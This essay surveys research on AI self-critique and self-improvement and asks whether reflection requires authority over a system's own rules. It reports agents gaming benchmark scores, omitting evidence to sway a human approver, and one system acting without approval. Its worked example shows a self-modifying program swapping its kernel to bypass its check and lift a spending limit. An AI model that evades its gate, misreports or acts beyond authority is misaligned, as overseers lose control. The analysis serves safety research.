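# Whether reflection and self-critique in AI systems require authority over their own rules

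## What reflection, self-critique and authority over rules mean

In artificial intelligence, reflection is a system's examination of its own outputs, procedures or rules, which may lead it to propose changes to them. Self-critique is the narrower practice of judging its own output or plan against some standard. Both are now common. Language models reread and revise their drafts, and coding agents rewrite parts of their own software. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, about three quarters of them from 2026.

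A system's self-examination can extend to the rules it works under, and someone or something then has to decide whether to change them. Meta-authority is the power to decide one's own rules, not just to propose them. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs this power to reflect well, and about whether a system that keeps improving itself will end up with it anyway. These two disputes are often confused with each other.

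### The loop and what it changes

Suppose a company lets a software agent buy its equipment. The agent must ask a person before it spends more than $500. After some months, it notices that the person approves nearly every request for slightly more than that, and it proposes raising the limit to $600.

The loop has three steps: propose a change, judge it, and adopt it. The proposer is the part of a system that suggests an action or a change. The gate is the procedure, automatic or human, that accepts or rejects the suggestion before it takes effect. In the example, the agent is the proposer and the person is the gate. A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change and complete if it never rejects a good one. A person who approves everything is a complete but very unsound gate, because they accept every bad change as well.

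The loop can act on an output, a procedure or the rule by which changes are judged. The agent corrects an output when it notices that it ordered the wrong toner cartridge and fixes the order. It changes a procedure when it starts comparing several suppliers before it buys. If it suggests that the limit should rise automatically whenever the approval rate passes 95%, it is proposing a change to the rule for judging changes. The $500 limit is partly a procedure and partly a rule of judgment. It governs spending, but it also determines which of the agent's actions a person reviews, so raising it removes some actions from review at the gate.

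The survey by Chen and colleagues turns on much the same distinction. They define self-improvement as a system's part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better", and they ask separately what the system improves and who validates the improvement. Bounded self-refinement, in their terms, improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. Nearly all the papers they collected are of this kind. Systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" with no human in the loop are rare. (A single annotator, helped by keyword rules, did the sorting, so the proportions are rough.)

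A system can rewrite much of its own procedure without changing its evaluator. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that modifies it into one editable program, so the program can rewrite the code that produces its next rewrite. In the main experiments, however, the tasks, the evaluation protocol and the method for choosing which earlier version to build on stayed fixed. For that reason, the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the experiments as falling short of full openness.

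### Koch's hierarchy of rules

A more exact vocabulary for these levels comes from Koch (2026), in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?*, a theoretical paper that covers human minds and machines together. Koch starts from an ordinary dynamical system, in which the next state follows from the present one by a law, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). The state x changes and the law f never does. For the system to change its own way of working, it must carry that way of working inside its state, as an object p that it can identify and replace. Each step then yields a new state and a new process together:

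(xₜ₊₁, pₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, pₜ)

But now F stays fixed, as f did before. One could add a rule that modifies F, another that modifies that rule, and so on indefinitely. Koch concludes that any coherent self-modifying system has, at each moment, some core that it is not modifying.

The result is a hierarchy. R₀ is the most concrete behaviour, R₁ governs how R₀ changes, R₂ governs R₁, and so on. At the top is the "teleological norm", the ultimate criterion for evaluating everything below it. For the purchasing agent, R₀ would be an individual order, R₁ the $500 limit, R₂ the procedure for changing that limit, and the teleological norm the company's standard for good purchasing.

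The words "at each moment" matter because Koch allows that the level which serves as the core today may be revised tomorrow. For safety, one usually wants a core that is fixed in a stricter sense, with rules that no permitted change of the system can ever revise. The regress argument does not establish such a core. *Metamimetic Games*, an older model of social imitation, also treats agents as hierarchies of rules acting on one another. The highest rules in this model may be fixed preferences, "that nevertheless have to come from somewhere", or traits that the agent can itself modify.

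The argument also proves less about values than it seems to. It shows only that F, the machinery that carries out the change, has to stay fixed, and F may be nothing more than the interpreter that runs the program. A self-rewriting Python program runs on the same interpreter throughout, and the interpreter hardly constrains what the program pursues. A spending policy would be part of the fixed machinery only if a designer put it there.

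Koch then distinguishes four regimes by the level that a modification reaches. The last column of the table applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Regime | What changes | Koch's example in living things | Koch's example in machines | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | Nothing | Spinal reflex | Finite automaton | Places orders, asks above $500 |
| 2. Local | Only the lowest-level rules | Conditioning | Gradient descent on a network's weights | Gets better at picking suppliers |
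| 3. Structural | Any rule below the top one | Switching the rule in a card-sorting test | Systems that learn a learning rule | Moves the limit, under the same idea of good purchasing |
| 4. Teleological revision | The top rule | Therapy that revises beliefs about worrying; becoming a parent | Largely still a research programme | Changes what counts as good purchasing |

The distinction between regimes 2 and 3 has the best evidence. Patients with certain frontal lesions keep sorting cards by colour even when the experimenter repeatedly tells them they are wrong, but their simple conditioning works normally. So the abilities to adjust behaviour and to replace a rule can fail separately, at least in people. The evidence for regime 4 is weaker. Koch concedes that the therapy studies have not yet shown that beliefs change before patients improve, and that the framework has no formal account of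 how the core moves.

Regime 4 also brings a difficulty that Koch calls the teleological lock. A change to the top criterion must be judged by some criterion. Any substantial change will tend to fail by the current one, and using a different one requires explaining where it comes from. People get past the lock without really solving it. Bereavement changes what they care about without their choosing it, or they choose to have a child, knowing that parenthood will change their priorities in ways they cannot foresee. An AI system might instead run a copy of itself under the new criterion, observe what becomes of the copy, and judge the result by the old criterion.

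Besides the levels, Koch separates three sets of rules. Effective rules are the ones that actually operate. Represented rules are those of which the system has some description, often partial or wrong. Causally accessible rules are those that the system has the power to modify. A person can see the strength of a synapse on a brain scan and be unable to do anything about it, which is representation without access. A network under gradient descent is the reverse case: its weights change, and it has no description of the learning that changes them. (In places Koch lists the learning rule itself as accessible here, which sits badly with the definition, since that rule stays constant; the paper's own summary of the regimes lists the weights.)

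The rule in force, or effective rule, is the rule that actually governs behaviour, whether or not it matches the written one. For example, a company's policy may limit orders to $500, while its payment software checks only the price before tax and shipping. The rule in force then allows a $500 order that comes to $540 with tax and shipping.

Koch holds that humans know their values fairly well and their low-level operations hardly at all, while the reverse is true of self-modifying machines, which have no representation of their top rule. This is plausible for older architectures and for systems whose top rule is a reward signal outside the program, but it fits a language-model agent less well. The purchasing agent can read the company's policy in its instructions and argue about whether the policy is sensible, though it has no access to the setting.

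Access also differs from permission, and the framework covers only access. The write perimeter is everything a system can alter, which may include more than anyone intended. An agent that has the password to the settings file can change the limit, even if nobody has given it the authority to do so.

### Observing, proposing, influencing, deciding

The purchasing agent observes a rule when it counts approvals and refusals around the $500 limit. It proposes a change when it asks to raise the limit to $600. It decides if the new limit takes effect without anyone else's approval. Influence lies between proposing and deciding, and is the hardest of the four to see from outside. For example, the agent might report that the person approved 48 of the last 50 requests between $500 and $600, but leave out that the other two were fraudulent invoices. The person would still decide, but the agent would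 have influenced the decision by choosing the evidence.

An AI agent can observe its own work with very little authority over the process. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes the Station, an environment where AI agents do research and must review their past work every 50 ticks of the environment's clock. The designers control the schedule, the prompts and the choice of reviewer. For three turns, the environment replaces the agent's underlying model with GPT-5.5, which the designers had found more rigorous, and instructs it to write as an outside human expert. It is therefore unclear how far the review counts as self-examination, though it can still affect what the agent does afterwards.

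*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a stronger form of influence. One step of its system, called "reflect", examines the reasoning so far instead of the evidence in the case, and directs the next step, for example towards a source that the system has not yet retrieved. "Reflect" is also used when another step has challenged the conclusion and found weaknesses. If the challenge relied on authority pressure or attacked a different subject, "reflect" preserves the conclusion. The step therefore comes close to deciding a case, but it does not decide the system's rules.

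*XI.1* (2026), a set of study notes on a research programme called Axionic, turns the boundary into a constraint under which reflection may observe, model and refuse, but may not decide unless an authority explicitly permits it. The constraint is aimed at privilege that nobody can inspect, such as unlogged defaults or a process that silently narrows the options. By that standard, the missing invoices are already a violation, even though the agent never touched the limit. It is odd that refusal is permitted, since a veto is also a decision, if only that nothing happens. The notes set out a design programme and expressly do not claim that its results would show a system to be useful or aligned.

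In a same-gate design, a system's proposals to change itself go through the same gate as its other actions, so a request for a higher spending limit would go through the same check as a $700 purchase.

### The necessity claim and the inevitability claim

The necessity claim is that useful reflection requires meta-authority. In the example, this would mean that an agent that cannot set its own limit cannot properly use what it has learned from the approvals. The inevitability claim is that recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, ends in meta-authority. In the example, an agent that kept improving would eventually set the limit itself, whatever the company arranged at first.

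Either claim can hold without the other. The agent's criticism might be fully useful as advice, while each round of improvement still widens its access until it controls the limit. Or an agent without meta-authority might learn less, and the company might accept the loss and keep the setting locked. Evidence that advice works well is therefore little help in predicting where a long process of self-improvement leads.

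In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) come close to claiming that reflection requires authority over one's own rules. They argue that sustained and general self-improvement requires agents to evaluate and adapt their own learning, a process they call intrinsic when the agent makes the ongoing decisions that shape its learning. But they want humans and agents to share these responsibilities, and an agent that controls how it learns has much less authority than one that controls every rule it works under.

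Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position through a regress argument. A fixed modifying agent limits what the system below it can become, and adding another agent above it only moves the limit up a level. They conclude that the system must be able to modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. Koch derives a fixed core from the same regress. The two conclusions are compatible because a system can rewrite all its procedures while the criterion for judging them stays fixed, which is how the main *Hyperagents* experiments worked.

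Some definitions settle the matter in advance. Tomforde and colleagues require a self-reflective system to be able to define new goals, which makes the necessity claim nearly true by definition. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) adopts their account of computational self-reflection but makes humans an essential part of the process, where the original only allowed for them. Chen and colleagues reserve the phrase "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that modify the criteria of improvement along with themselves. If recursive self-improvement means only that, the inevitability claim is true by definition. The claim remains an open question under the broader definition, improvement in the capacity to improve.

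Long-term stability is a separate property, which means that the rules in force stay within what the people responsible have authorised, even after a long series of self-changes. An agent with full meta-authority might keep its limit at $500 forever, while an agent with none might have its limit raised through many small increases that each looked acceptable to the person who approved them. This gradual change is called drift. Koch's analysis doesn't protect against drift, because it requires the criterion to stay fixed only while a given change is being judged, and the criterion may change between judgments.

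Long-term stability also differs from an agent's loyalty to its own preferences. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because, by his present preferences, the result would be terrible. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would refuse a change of purpose for the same reason. Both are consistent under reflection, whether or not anyone authorised what they want. The purchasing agent may have no preference about its limit. In that case, the person who answers its requests and a settings file it cannot write to keep the limit in place.

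## Whether useful self-critique needs power to change the rules

If useful reflection requires authority over the rules, a system that cannot change the standard it works under should gain little from criticising itself. Several well-known systems provide a test of this, because their designers wrote the standard and left the model to apply it.

### Criticism under a standard that people wrote

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one language model draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, without further training. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it sounds like fun and is a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then scores this reply out of 3 on each of ten aspects. It gives full marks for fluency and safety but only 1 for being informative, because the reply contains nothing about the game, for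 a total of 20 out of 30. In the rewrite, the model asks whether the user has played before and suggests some beginner tutorials on YouTube. The loop runs up to three times, and the rewrite with the highest total becomes the answer.

Because the model does the scoring, it both proposes changes to a single reply and decides whether to accept them. But the researchers chose the ten aspects it scores and wrote the sample scores and explanations that show it what a 1 or a 3 looks like. The model has no opportunity to object to the list of aspects.

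The criticism still helped. Human judges comparing GPT-4's replies preferred the refined version in 54% of cases and the first draft in 16%, and rated the rest as equal.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a similar cycle to train an assistant to be less harmful. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then give the model a prewritten instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it responds that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, the model advises the user not to do it. The researchers repeated this several times for each answer, drawing a principle at random from a short list each time, and then trained the model on the final versions. The model's criticism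 therefore affected its later behaviour without changing the list of principles.

That list, the "constitution" of the title, had about ten principles. Bai and colleagues say they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and they thought a larger group of stakeholders should rework them. Even with this makeshift list, asking for a critique first made the revisions less harmful than asking for a revision straight away.

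Both systems count against the simple claim that useful self-critique requires the power to change the rules. The models they used are long out of date, but that hardly matters here, because even one case of useful criticism without that power shows that it is possible.

### What limits a model's criticism of itself

Self-Refine did badly where the model could not tell whether it had made a mistake. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good. The gains were more than 5% when an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong. The right to redefine a correct answer would not have given ChatGPT the information it needed to find a slip in its arithmetic.

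Chen and colleagues similarly summarise an influential 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues as finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking them to try can make their answers worse. Since then, almost every new system in the survey has based its criticism on something outside the model, such as a test run or a retrieved document. Papers on unaided self-correction have become rare, so there is less direct evidence on how well newer models would correct themselves without help.

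The limited evidence mostly points the same way. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues describe, models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside check. The amount each round changed the answer fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round increased the changes again. But the study measured change rather than correctness, so a model that stopped because it had already found the right answer would look much the same. Another analysis in the survey suggests that unaided self-correction is still somewhat useful for rechecking explicit constraints, such as a word limit, but less so for open-ended reasoning.

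*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) still describes self-correction as fragile and often dependent on prompts, verifiers or other scaffolding. But the studies it cites for this all date from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about 2026 models.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Agents running on GPT-5.5 reviewed scientific papers, and one of these reviewers accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra reviewed code, and only the best of these reviewers rejected most of the patches that failed the tests. In both cases one agent judged another's work, which is not quite self-critique, and the models ran at low reasoning effort. Still, the reviewers were too lenient,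 and more authority over the rules would not have made them stricter.

### Rewriting the agent under a fixed benchmark

Self-Refine and Constitutional AI revise answers. Systems that revise themselves might still need the power to change their rules for self-critique to be useful, since the standard has to serve for many rounds of change.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves its own source code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version tests changes by experiment instead of requiring a proof.

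Each round starts by picking a parent from an archive of earlier versions of the agent. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature to add, and writes that feature into its code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A high score makes a version more likely to become a parent later. The agent cannot modify the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and the underlying language model stays the same throughout.

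After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so the search scores were somewhat inflated. Much of the improvement still carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

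Some of the new features were a kind of self-critique. For example, the agent began to make several attempts at a task and have another model evaluate them and pick the best. It found this better way to check its work without having any say in what counted as a solved task.

The researchers also ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications and was never modified itself. Gains in that version tapered off quickly. This supports a weaker claim, close to the one Liu and van der Schaar make, that a system improves further if it can change its procedures for improving, but it isn't evidence that the system must also control the benchmark.

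A fixed benchmark can also fail. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that some edits raised a score without fixing the fault it was supposed to track. The agent could do this without authority over the score because the score was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted. Such authority would have given the agent another way to raise the score without fixing the fault. One option they think worth exploring is a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agent cannot modify.

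### Replacing the evaluator

Some tasks, such as writing a good scientific paper, have no test suite that could serve as a fixed benchmark. This is one reason Iacob and colleagues let the evaluator improve along with the agents it evaluates.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one fixed reviewer agent grades the papers that the writer agents produce, while rival reviewers develop. When the epoch ends, the program tests all the reviewers on papers with real accept or reject decisions. The best-scoring rival replaces the current reviewer only if it scores higher.

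The score is a deliberately cautious estimate of how often a reviewer is right:

BB(e) = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

Here S and F are the numbers of reviewer e's right and wrong verdicts, and the Beta distribution describes the uncertainty about its true accuracy given those counts. A reviewer that was right on 80 of 100 papers scores about 73%, while one that was right on 8 of 10 scores only about 53%, so a reviewer is unlikely to win because of a short lucky streak.

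The paper also gives a limit on the damage from a mistaken replacement. Let Q be a reviewer's exact score on the full set of decisions. If every estimate is within η of the exact score, and the reviewer with the highest estimate wins, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If each estimate is accurate to within 2 percentage points, the new reviewer can be at most 4 points worse than the old one. This makes the gate almost sound, but only as a measure of agreement with the recorded decisions. If those decisions are biased, a reviewer that copies the bias will still pass the gate.

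The Red Queen system has less authority than its description suggests. It revises its evaluator but cannot alter the recorded decisions or the program that makes the comparison. A rival reviewer is in effect a proposal that has to pass a test built by people.

The results are mixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, one search used a code reviewer that improved along the way to supplement the ordinary tests. The resulting coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. On Polyglot the gap was smaller, 71.7% compared with 69.9%. In writing mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a hand-designed pipeline averaged 4.07, which is not a clear difference given standard errors of about 0.4.

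For scientific papers, the average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. It is hard to tell from this how much better the papers were, because the average covers four automated reviewers (one of them a product of the same search) whose results differ widely. One reviewer accepted 86% of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 5%.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the score now measures something else. Iacob and colleagues guard against this in two ways. Whenever a new reviewer takes over, the program erases every score that depended on the old one. They also use the same panel to judge every writer's finished papers.

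Systems that revise their evaluators are still unusual. Of the 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 393 are about improvement during use, a category that includes both Self-Refine and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 340 are about improvement through training. Another 318 are about evaluators, and 82% of those are from 2026. Those 318 cover all work on judges, rubrics and verifiers, and Chen and colleagues don't separately count the systems that revise their own. They do see a trend, with at least five separate lines of research in 2026 that improve the evaluator instead of holding it fixed.

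### When the standard itself is wrong

The best argument that useful self-critique needs power to change the rules is the case of a critic bound to a bad standard. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to judge every order by price alone. The cheapest toner cartridges leak, and the office throws a third of them away. However carefully the agent reviews its orders, it will judge the leaky cartridges to be the right choice, and getting better at self-critique will only make it better at finding the cheapest cartridge.

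Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for cases where a self-improving loop is honest, stable and well checked from outside, but still pursues an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. They argue that this is harder to detect than other failures, which leave traces in quantities the loop already tracks. Recognizing that the objective is wrong requires a point of view outside the loop's own criteria. They admit that their evidence is scattered. In one study, records of earlier failures helped agents make faster progress on open-ended tasks, but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the previous approach.

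The Red Queen experiments contain a clearer example. Reviewers selected only for agreement with past decisions were too easy on machine-written papers, so the researchers changed the criterion. After each replacement, new reviewers also earned credit for rejecting machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. This counts every such acceptance as a mistake, even if the paper deserved it. The search then found a reviewer that accepted machine-written and human papers at similar rates. It agreed with the recorded decisions 80% of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The lenient reviewer would therefore have won under the original criterion, much as Koch's teleological lock predicts. The standard had to change, but it was changed by the researchers rather than the system.

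This suggests a reply to the necessity claim, that finding a fault in a standard is a separate job from changing it. The purchasing agent can tell the company that a third of the cartridges are thrown away, and propose counting the waste as part of the price. To do that, it needs the waste figures and someone to report them to. Without those figures, authority over the standard wouldn't help, because the agent would have no reason to change anything.

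Chen and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that ran the later training stages of a language model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, its development score kept reaching new highs while its performance on an external target did not change. The system noticed this and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate.

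This only partly supports the reply, because the system also acted, without human approval, on what it had detected. But people had set its objective and the range of things it could try, and it changed neither. It also needed the external target to detect that anything was wrong. If it had needed permission to stop relying on the score, the correction would have come later, though a day's delay would have mattered little in a run of several weeks.

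The reply depends on the critic having somewhere to report the fault. Self-Refine prompts the model for scores on ten aspects, and Constitutional AI prompts it to identify harmful content. A model that found one of the principles misguided would have no place to say so. A developer could provide one by showing the model its constitution and asking which principles conflict or have led to bad answers. The developer would then read the comments and decide what to change. The model could thus criticise even the highest written rules it works under without having the power to change them.

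Such comments may well be mistaken. In SoundnessBench, another study in the survey, twelve frontier models judged research proposals and were consistently more optimistic than human reviewers. A developer can discard a bad comment, but if the model could change the constitution, the same misjudgement would become a rule.

The remaining argument that useful self-critique requires authority over the rules is mostly about cost. The purchasing agent's reports do no good if the company ignores them, and if the company takes a month to answer, it pays for another month of leaking toner. An agent with authority to change the standard would avoid that delay, but it would change the standard just as quickly when it was wrong.

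## The argument that a self-rewriting system can reach its own rules

A system that may only criticise its rules could still gain control of them later, if its own improvement eventually puts them within reach. The argument for the inevitability claim has three premises:

1. Improvement that keeps compounding must eventually change the improver, the part of the system that produces the improvements.
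2. The improver includes the test that decides which changes to keep.
3. That test is one of the system's own rules.

The conclusion is that a system which keeps improving will end up deciding its own rules. Each of the three premises can be disputed, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow even if they are all true.

### Whether improvement has to reach the improver

There is good evidence that changing the improver helps. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues compared their self-editing program with a version whose improver never changed. In reviewing scientific papers, the self-editing program reached a test score of 0.71, while the version with the fixed improver stayed at 0.

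They then froze improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. After 50 rounds the best agents scored 0.63, while the original improver still scored 0. The zero is less striking than it looks because the starting agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format, though the original improver usually couldn't fix even that. Transferring the evolved improver without its accompanying agent produced nearly the whole gain, 0.62.

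It is less clear that such gains compound. When the improver could keep changing for 200 rounds, programs that started from an evolved version reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The objection to this premise is that a fixed improver can also improve a system a great deal. Self-play made neural networks superhuman at Go and chess using a learning algorithm that people designed and that never changed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds a theoretical reason. If a system's outside resources have a fixed specification, one unchanging program can simulate the whole series of rewritten improvers. Rewriting the improver may therefore make a system much faster, but it doesn't make new problems solvable in principle. Speed matters a great deal in practice, so the objection applies more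 to the word "must" in the premise than to the premise as a forecast.

### Whether the improver includes the test

The *Hyperagents* experiments count against the premise that the part of a system that makes improvements also includes the test that judges them. The improver made extensive changes, and they helped. It could read the results of earlier evaluations, but it could not change how agents were evaluated. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which compares several systems of this kind, also places evaluation outside what the improver can change.

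The premise does fit another kind of test in these experiments. Without being told to, the program wrote a performance tracker to compare results across versions and a memory to store its conclusions. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. The program used this test to decide what to try next and could rewrite it freely, but it could not rewrite the score that determined which versions were likely to have descendants.

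The Red Queen system comes closest to the premise, since its evaluators are part of the editable workspace. Iacob and colleagues found that 83% of the accepted edits in their DeepSWE run, and 90% on Polyglot, changed code that the coder and the code reviewer shared. An edit meant to improve the coder would often change its reviewer as well. But the fixed set of recorded decisions still determined which reviewer took over.

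There may be growing pressure to make the test part of what the system can rewrite. Iacob and colleagues believe that benchmarking has to evolve automatically if AI systems are to exceed what fixed evaluation allows. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly proposes as a law that verification, not capability, limits how far self-improvement can go, so the way to extend self-improvement is to build verifiers. But a better test need not be one the system can rewrite. According to the paper, another of its proposed laws would be refuted if gains made against a reference point the system can rewrite survived a check against one it can't.

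### Whether the test is one of the system's rules

The third premise conflates tests of quality, which determine whether a change is an improvement, with rules of permission, which determine what the system may do. The purchasing agent could completely rewrite how it scores suppliers without changing its $500 limit.

Sometimes a system can use the same procedure to change both its skills and its rules for admitting them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that stores skills for later use. If it keeps one unsafe skill, that skill affects the tasks in which the system uses it. But the system might also revise its admission procedure so that new skills bypass security checks, which can affect many later updates. The premise that a self-rewriting system can reach its own rules is true in this case, and it matters because changing the admission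 procedure can have wider effects than changing one skill.

Even if all three premises hold, a person might still approve each change to the test, as the purchasing agent's manager might approve a limit of $600. Improvement would then have extended to the rule, but the agent would only have proposed the change. The argument establishes meta-authority only if the system can also make such changes by itself.

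### A program that can rebuild its own text

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026; not the *Hyperagents* group) offer a mathematical result that seems to fill this gap. They argue that one kind of program can rewrite every part of itself, including its test.

To rewrite itself completely, a program needs its own full text to work from, and a finite text cannot contain an exact copy of itself plus anything else. The solution is for the program to contain a description from which it can rebuild the whole. The simplest example is a program that prints its own source code, here in Python:

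```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text in quotation marks is the description. The program uses it twice, as a template and as the content that fills the template, and the result is the entire line. In the 1940s John von Neumann used the same idea for a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine follows its blueprint to build a new machine and also copies the blueprint without interpreting it, so the new machine has a blueprint too.

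A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene makes the idea general. For any computable procedure f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e such that

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the function that e computes, and ≃ means the two programs give the same output for every input. In other words, a programmer can write a program as if it had its own source code to work on.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply this to a loop with three operations. A simulator f_T runs the program's source for at most T steps. An evaluator V turns the record of that run into a verdict, and a modifier M uses the verdict and the source to write a successor:

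e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

The successor then replaces the original and repeats the loop. Each program contains the description, a kernel that runs the loop, a block of parameters, and a payload, which can be any other text. The parameters record which M and V to use, the value of T, and where in the text execution starts.

### Install, delegate, rewrite

According to their Theorem A1, on the completeness of self-modification, a program of this kind can reach any source code in a finite number of steps, and every program along the way still runs the loop. Some series of steps can rewrite each region of the body and update the description to match.

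The proof has two phases. In the first, an evaluator accepts everything while a modifier steps through all possible payloads, starting with the shortest, until the payload contains the target text. In the second, a modifier ignores its input and outputs the target.

The kernel needs more care because it does the rewriting. If it overwrote the instruction it was executing with arbitrary text, the program would break down halfway. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore replace it in three steps. The program first installs the new kernel in its payload as inactive text. It then delegates by changing the starting point so that its successor runs the new kernel. Finally, it rewrites the old kernel, which is now inactive.

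A small purchasing program shows how this works:

```
DESCRIPTION   an encoded copy of everything below
KERNEL        K1: rebuild own source, test it, draft a change;
              if CHECK passes, output the draft,
              otherwise output the old source
PARAMETERS    CHECK = "LIMIT is 500 in the draft"
              start at K1
PAYLOAD       LIMIT = 500
```

Suppose that the modifier drafts a move to a new kernel, K2, which runs the same loop but skips the check.

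| Step | Kernel region | Execution starts at | Payload | Check on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | K1 | K1 | LIMIT = 500 | |
| Install | K1 | K1 | LIMIT = 500, text of K2 | Passes |
| Delegate | K1, now inactive | K2 | LIMIT = 500, text of K2 | Passes |
| Rewrite | Blank | K2 | LIMIT = 500, text of K2 | K2 skips it |

In the next round the program can raise the limit to 5,000. The check never failed because it tested only the limit, which was 500 every time the check ran.

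The new kernel, K2, carries out the last of the three steps, so the handover works only if K2 can run the loop. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang state the result too broadly, for any candidate kernel.

### Whether the program would take the first step

The purchasing program loses its check because its modifier happens to draft these changes and its check happens to accept them. If the check had also required the starting point to stay the same, the program could not have delegated. It would have output its old source instead, then drafted and rejected the same change again in the next round.

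Theorem A1 covers every starting program, so it seems to avoid this. But its proof replaces the starting program's own evaluator and modifier with an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier chosen for the purpose.

This conflicts with how Zhang, Yuan and Zhang define a step, which is the move from a program to the successor it outputs when it runs its stored operators on its own source. The successor depends on nothing else, so each program has exactly one successor and can produce only one sequence of programs. If the stored modifier always returns the source unchanged, the program can reach only itself.

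Taken literally, the theorem is false, because under this definition no starting program can reach every source code. The sequence ends once it reaches a text that cannot run the loop, such as a program that only prints "hello", so it cannot also reach one that only prints "goodbye".

The reachability claim becomes true if someone may choose new operators at every step, but it is then close to trivial, because a modifier that outputs the target reaches it in one step. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang make the same point about the kernel, and value the three-step version because the program keeps working throughout. In a remark on the theorem, they also concede that a real evaluator restricts which path the system takes, though in their view it does not restrict which source codes are reachable in principle.

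"Reachable" here means only that the program's layout protects nothing from rewriting. If the purchasing agent can write to its settings file, every limit is reachable, because it could enter any number there. It may still never change a limit, and the theorem doesn't address whether it has a motive to do so.

The Gödel machine shows how large the difference between reachable and reached can be. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* also notes, this machine may rewrite even the part of itself that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved a suitable statement of benefit. Roughly, it must prove that

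u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

where u is the reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that they can turn their own program into a Gödel machine by replacing V and M and adding a set of axioms and a measure of utility. The new evaluator accepts a change only with a valid proof. If the search finds none within its budget, the modifier makes no change.

The kernel and the layout are the same as before, so by the argument of Theorem A1 every text is still reachable. The program adopts whatever its modifier drafts when the evaluator accepts everything, but it may never rewrite itself under the evaluator that requires proof. That evaluator is sound as long as its axioms are true, though it is far from complete, since it rejects every good change that it cannot prove to be good.

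### What Corollary A1 means for a gate

Corollary A1 applies the theorem to safety rules. If a rule is written in the program's source, some series of steps can rewrite it. The evaluator can veto those steps, but it is also in the source, so a series of steps can remove the veto too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that an unconditional guarantee needs enforcement outside the program's write perimeter, by hardware, a separate runtime or an institution.

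The corollary has the same weakness as the theorem, because a program can keep a rule indefinitely without outside help if its check rejects every draft that alters the rule, the check, the rest of the parameters or the kernel. The corollary still holds because of the word "unconditional", since the internal arrangement works only if every change goes through the check and the check has no gaps. The purchasing program lost its limit through a single gap.

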